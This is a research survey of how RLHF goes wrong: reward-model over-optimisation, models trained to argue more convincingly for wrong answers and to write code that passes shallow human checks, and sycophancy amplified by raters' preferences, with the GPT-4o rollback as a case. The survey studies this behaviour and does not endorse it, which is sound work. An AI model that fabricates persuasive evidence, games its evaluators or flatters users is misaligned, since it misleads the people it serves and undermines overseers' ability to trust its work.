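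An ensemble of reward models cannot remove an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five consistently beat single models, especially when the members differed in pretraining. But policies trained against these ensembles still wrote overlong summaries and overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy converges on whatever bias remains.

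Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because raters judge the unusual answers the policy now gives and developers retrain the reward model on their choices. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score, assuming every round works as well as the first. In the reinforcement learning example with b = 0.5, four rounds would add 1.9 to a peak of 1.36. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after the third.

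### Measurements on current models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. True quality again peaked at a point that depended on the reward model. The earlier study had found no clean rule for the effect of data, but in this one the highest achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

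This growth is very slow. If the trend continued, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and would put the figure at 150 million. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but the study involved no human raters and trained no policies.

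Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. Larger reward models again gave better results, even when they were larger than the policy. In many runs, quality also peaked and then fell, but the timing varied. With reward models that reasoned before judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that the policy's size hardly matters, although these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence.

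Weakening the constraint towards the reference model by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 generally improved quality, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. This trend doesn't contradict the older results, because the recorded KL divergences stayed below about 1 nat and the policies had probably not reached their peak quality.

The reasoning reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons than models that gave a verdict directly, but policies trained against the reasoning models reached lower peak gold scores in seven of eight settings. This ranking depends on the gold model, and a different AI judge preferred the direct models' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. High gold scores also coincided with repetitive writing, and in one setting 94% of a policy's stories opened with the same line.

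Other work supports the view that test accuracy poorly predicts how well a reward model will work in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but did worse in PPO, because they started from a different model than the policy did or were trained on different kinds of prompt.

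Avoiding a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

All these repairs are meant to make the reward model predict raters' preferences more accurately, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A poor reward model might miss this preference, but a perfect one would reproduce it, and training with a weak KL penalty would then push the policy towards giving the wrong answer almost every time.

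## Errors and flattery that raters reward

Raters approve some wrong answers because they cannot find the error in the time they have, and others because the answer agrees with the person who asked.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. They trained models on two tasks with known answers, then paid people to judge the models' work under a time limit.

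In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

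The researchers started from 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on example answers and trained them further with PPO, using three rewards. For question-answering, one reward model learned from people's untimed judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated evaluators. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

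For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. The model's correctness barely changed, but people's judgements of it did:

| | Question-answering, task-specific reward | Question-answering, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
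| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from the model failing on different questions. Evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions' arguments and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain the increase either.

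The evaluators' comments show that both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF and more convincing afterwards. In one case, the model made up a quotation full of figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also picked out lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler.

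The trained model's programs were harder to read than the earlier version's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five of these tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was laid out clearly enough that the error was easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

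PPO makes whatever earned the reward more probable, so all of this can happen without any intention to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The imperfect rewards therefore caused most of the effect. Errors of this kind may also be hard to detect automatically. A method that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

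### What the question-answering model could read

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The program cut the question-answering model's input to 482 tokens during training, so the model received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that about 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

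A model in this position can learn little about which answer is correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, their models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer Llama model that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the model or prompts.

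The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the limits were part of the design, because people checking a model's work often cannot read everything either. They pointed to earlier research in which human judges did not see the whole text. But those judges had other ways to check an argument, and the 2024 paper does not mention that training cut the passages short.

The criticism removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the question-answering model to persuade instead of getting the answer right. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the two question-answering rewards and did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether people would catch the corrected model's errors. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more convincingly when it is wrong.

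The programming result is less affected. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most problems were complete, and the reward partly reflected correctness. The result is still evidence that a model trained against shallow checks can learn to pass similar checks made by people. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is real, and note that it has already appeared in systems trained on users' feedback.

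### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is affirming what a user believes or has done when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error in discussing it. When a user questioned its answer and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

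To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that resembles the Bradley–Terry model but builds the score gap from the features:

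P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. α measures how much the feature matters to raters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did.

No feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

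Optimisation can enlarge a small preference among raters. If 56% of raters prefer one answer, 6 points above an even split, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would multiply that answer's relative odds by about 11.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on these comparisons, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured. However, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the conversation it scored began with a request for truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

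A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive answers endorsing the misconception higher than brief corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the most difficult misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

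These workers had not written the prompts and did not necessarily hold the false belief, so many may have failed to recognise the better argument. The researchers also made the test deliberately severe by instructing a model to agree persuasively, drawing 4,096 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

### When agreement is the right answer

Raters may prefer agreement partly because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated justified from unjustified agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers played the user. In Chatbot Arena, real users judged answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader decided whether each user claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it.

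| | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal agreement | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

All three datasets leaned towards agreement, partly because agreement was sometimes appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the answer that agreed less.

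Raters' preference for flattery depends on who they are, what they are judging and what instructions they have, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters like it. Agreement can also cause trouble when the user is right. A reward model trained on many examples in which the user is right and the winning answer says so may learn to score agreement itself highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the datasets to test it.

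### From a tilt to a habit

Shapira and colleagues explain how raters' preference for agreement could pass to the finished model. Only pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it show how raters weigh agreement against correction. If raters tend to prefer the agreeing answers, the reward model scores those answers higher, and optimisation makes them more common.

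One test prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user adds a tentative guess that it can. Suppose the model can give only two answers, one that agrees and one that explains that muscle cannot become fat. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the resulting share of agreeing answers for two starting models.

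| Agreement in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

With a weak KL penalty, the first model almost always gives the user the wrong answer, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction. Conversely, if only 40% of raters preferred agreement, training with β = 0.1 would reduce the rate of agreement from 30% to less than 1%.

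The second model shifts less because it gives the correct facts high probability whatever the user suggests, so it rarely agrees with false suggestions to begin with. Better knowledge from pretraining can therefore protect against sycophancy, but if the penalty is weak enough, even sycophantic answers that make up only 1% of responses at first become common.

Real prompts have many possible answers, so training may not increase agreement with the user even if most raters prefer it. The reward depends on how decisively answers win as well as how often. Suppose raters prefer agreement to an ordinary correction 60% of the time, but one correction in ten is so clear that it beats agreement 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the clear corrections score 4.6 points above agreement. If half of the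 starting model's answers agree with the user, training with β = 1 reduces that share to 9%.

Shapira and colleagues prove the point with the opposite case, in which a few agreeing answers are so bad that they nearly always lose. These answers also pull the average reward for agreement below that for correction, but here the average predicts the direction of the change only when the KL penalty is strong. If one agreeing answer in ten wins 1% of the time and the rest win 60%, then with β = 1 agreement rises from 50% to 57%, because training discards the terrible answers and makes the popular ones more common.

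The argument also assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, for example because they form cycles, the average tilt among raters and the average gap in the learned reward can have opposite signs.

It is less certain why raters would favour agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. The large gap for invalid moral and personal claims in Chatbot Arena fits this, since its voters judge answers to their own prompts. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

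### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers from tests released by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all the answers.

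Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

The researchers next tested whether this tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and used best-of-n sampling on answers from a different model. As n increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

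The best-of-n result is good evidence for the last step, from reward to behaviour. The 30–40% figure is less secure because the researchers generated the answers with an instruction to support the user. That instruction probably also made the answers warmer and less hedged, and the reward models may have favoured that style. The researchers did not control for length or tone.

The experiment also used reward models that were already trained and involved no raters, so it cannot show how much of the tilt came from human choices. Companies often use larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

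### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The corrected reward is

r(y) − λ·A(y)

where λ is the size of the penalty. On prompts where the user is not mistaken, the reward stays the same. For the ideal policy to agree no more often than the starting model, λ has to be

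λ = max(0, β·ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among its other answers. In the muscle example, λ is 0.41 for every β. This exactly cancels the raters' tilt, so agreement stays at 30% or 1%. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training is unchanged.

The correction is minimal in a precise sense. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, it gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. To see why, call the ordinary result π* and the corrected policy π′. The penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer in π* by the same factor and then rescales the total to 1. For any other policy π, it follows that

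KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π*) + (λ/β)·(E′[A] − E_π[A])

where E′[A] and E_π[A] are the shares of agreeing answers under π′ and π. When the penalty is active, E′[A] equals the starting model's share. A policy that meets the condition cannot agree more often than that, so the last term is never negative. The first term is never negative either, and is zero only when π and π′ are the same. No other permitted policy can therefore be as close to π*.

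The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike, so it preserves the order of preference within each group. A clear correction, for example, keeps its advantage over a confusing one. A developer would not want to calculate λ for every prompt, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds sycophancy steady on average.

The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any that the starting model already had. It also needs a detector that can tell when a user is mistaken and when an answer endorses the mistake. An answer can endorse a mistake implicitly, by leaving out an objection or presenting only the favourable facts. Training would then push the policy towards agreeing answers that the detector misses, which is another form of over-optimisation.

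Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader gives some idea of how well a detector might work. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 answers, and did about as well on another 99. But the answers were fixed, and nobody had trained a model to get past the grader.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. No one has yet tested whether their minimal penalty keeps more of RLHF's other benefits than a cruder one would.

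### Replacing the raters

Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which would not inherit raters' biases. But an AI judge can have similar biases, depending on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

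The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics for 20 such values and, for comparison, against opposite rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The models trained to show the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the difference grew during training.

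The average effect was modest, at 3 percentage points, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that developers can accidentally reward sycophancy when they specify a quality that sounds harmless.

### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The newest included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. The test used 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw the model into agreement through tactics such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure.

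Rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. Post-trained models can therefore resist this kind of pressure almost completely. But developers use different data and methods at every stage, so the test cannot show which part of training caused the differences in rates.

Models gave in most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. The models were therefore least likely to offer a correction where it would probably be most useful, to someone who has not considered being wrong.

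Inappropriate agreement also rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

The messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so these rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary conversations. The effect of the profiles shows that a model's sycophancy depends on more than its training. An assistant that remembers its users may agree with them more than the same model did when its developer tested it without such memories.

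## Approval in the moment and judgement on reflection

Even a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would learn only what people approve of in the moment, which can differ from what they would prefer on reflection. People may not know what an answer will lead to, they may want something now that conflicts with a goal they hold more firmly, or the conversation may change what they want.

### Consequences that arrive after the rating

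Suppose someone asks how to confront a manager about unpaid overtime. They read a clear plan, like it and press thumbs-up. Whether the plan was any good depends on how the manager reacts the following week, and by then the rating is already in the training data.

People often act on personal advice from AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

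The advice temporarily lowered people's well-being, but at follow-up their well-being did not differ from the control group's. How people felt straight after the conversation was therefore a poor guide to its lasting effect. These are averages, so the advice could still have helped some people and hurt others.

Raters who don't know how a plan would turn out do not necessarily bias the reward. If they overestimate some plans and underestimate others by chance, their mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. The problem is greater when a visible feature of an answer makes raters expect too much of it. If they consistently overrate confident plans, for instance, the reward model learns to score confidence highly.

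### A desire that conflicts with a goal

People sometimes choose what they would rather not have chosen, even when they know the likely consequences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in either case.

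Economists call the host's reasoning revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues model how this inference fails on an online platform by dividing each user into a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item it wants and gives up a value of W by not doing something else. After each item, it wants another with probability q. The impulsive self makes the user continue to the next item with probability p, even if the deliberate self has had enough.

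Under these assumptions, the average length of a visit is

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its average net benefit to the deliberate self is

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those consumed on impulse afterwards. Take v = 1.5 and W = 1, values chosen for illustration:

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Items on impulse | Total | Net benefit |
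|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows have the same total, so a platform that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart, even though the benefit is seven times as large in one as in the other. In the last row, a visit does more harm than good, and a user who foresees this stops coming. Engagement can therefore climb steadily and then drop to zero. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer.

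Some signals used to train chatbots can reflect a passing desire rather than what the user would want on reflection. One example is Meta's prediction of whether a user would continue talking to one of its AI characters. Giving a thumbs-up is more deliberate than staying for one more message, but it can also express a passing desire. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a friend may badly want to hear that they were right, while also wanting to keep the friend.

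*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute. Reddit users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their imagined actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had set either to affirm their actions or not to.

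The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Vignettes, tone varied | Vignettes, stated source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

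People rated the affirming replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In the vignette experiment that varied the stated source, people gave lower ratings to replies they believed an AI had written, but those replies influenced them just as much. A preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title covered 1,604 of these people and left out the second experiment.

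Training on these quality ratings would reward answers that make people less likely to apologise. This is strong evidence that approval conflicts with one outcome, but weaker evidence about what people prefer on reflection, because Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants weeks later which reply they were glad to have received. They also measured intentions rather than actions. Mending a relationship is not always wise, and nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, as Reddit users had for the vignettes.

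The comparison also lacked a neutral reply, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its experiment with 1,099 people compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one whose answers had been stripped of validating language. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than users of the neutral model did.

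### Preferences that the conversations change

A single conversation may have little effect on what someone wants, but many people talk to the same assistant for months. If those conversations change their preferences, their early and late ratings reflect different standards.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a Llama model. They made these versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, which made it warmer and more eager to form a relationship, or subtracting the pattern, which made it colder and more formal.

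After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The relationship-seeking versions were still rated more engaging at the end, so the order in the first ratings was correct.

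People became more attached over time even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Each week they reported more sadness at the thought of the conversations ending, and this sadness rose faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions. After a month, people who had used those versions scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. The relationship-seeking versions brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

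About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which is a possible early sign of dependence but not a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test of sycophancy. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either used no AI or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. In each problem, the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group ended up almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

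The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-life social contact, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure only as exploratory. They suggest that being easily understood by an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Consistent with this, satisfaction fell most where the AI came closest to making people feel as understood as other people did.

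Repeated use seems to affect people's view of a model more than whether it remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

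None of these experiments trained a model on the participants' ratings. In standard RLHF, the reward covers one answer or conversation, so training doesn't reward the policy for making a user easier to please later. But developers collect new ratings for each generation of models, and users who have grown used to validation may rate it more highly. A reward based on whether users return would create a more direct incentive to influence them, because a policy could score well by making people dependent.

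### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in the company's own tests, then began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

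Several changes that each look harmless can add up. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the combined reward is 0.22 higher for the honest one. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the honest answer 90% of the time. Now suppose each of three changes cuts the honest answer's lead by 0.08. Any one of them lowers the honest answer's share to 80%, a drop that a tester might not notice. All three together put the honest answer 0.02 behind, and its share falls to 45%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

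Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automatic evaluations and gave the new version to a small share of users. The evaluations looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

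The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

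The episode shows that users can rate a model favourably even when its developer soon judges its behaviour unacceptable. It does not show that the thumbs-based reward alone caused the change, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the model with and without that reward. Complaints from users helped OpenAI find the problem, but it is unclear whether users changed their minds, since those who complained may not have been the ones who liked the model in testing.

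### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants, later looked for the same conflict in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading users' messages.

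The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. They define values as lasting principles rather than passing wishes. Those principles are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that relatives were spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send unchanged.

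Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The researchers then turned to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated interactions:

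| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The ratings in the last column are low because the classifier often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and users who regretted an action already knew its consequences when they gave their rating. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief usually still held it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly. Ratings therefore reflected this kind of harm mainly when the user had noticed it and returned to the same conversation.

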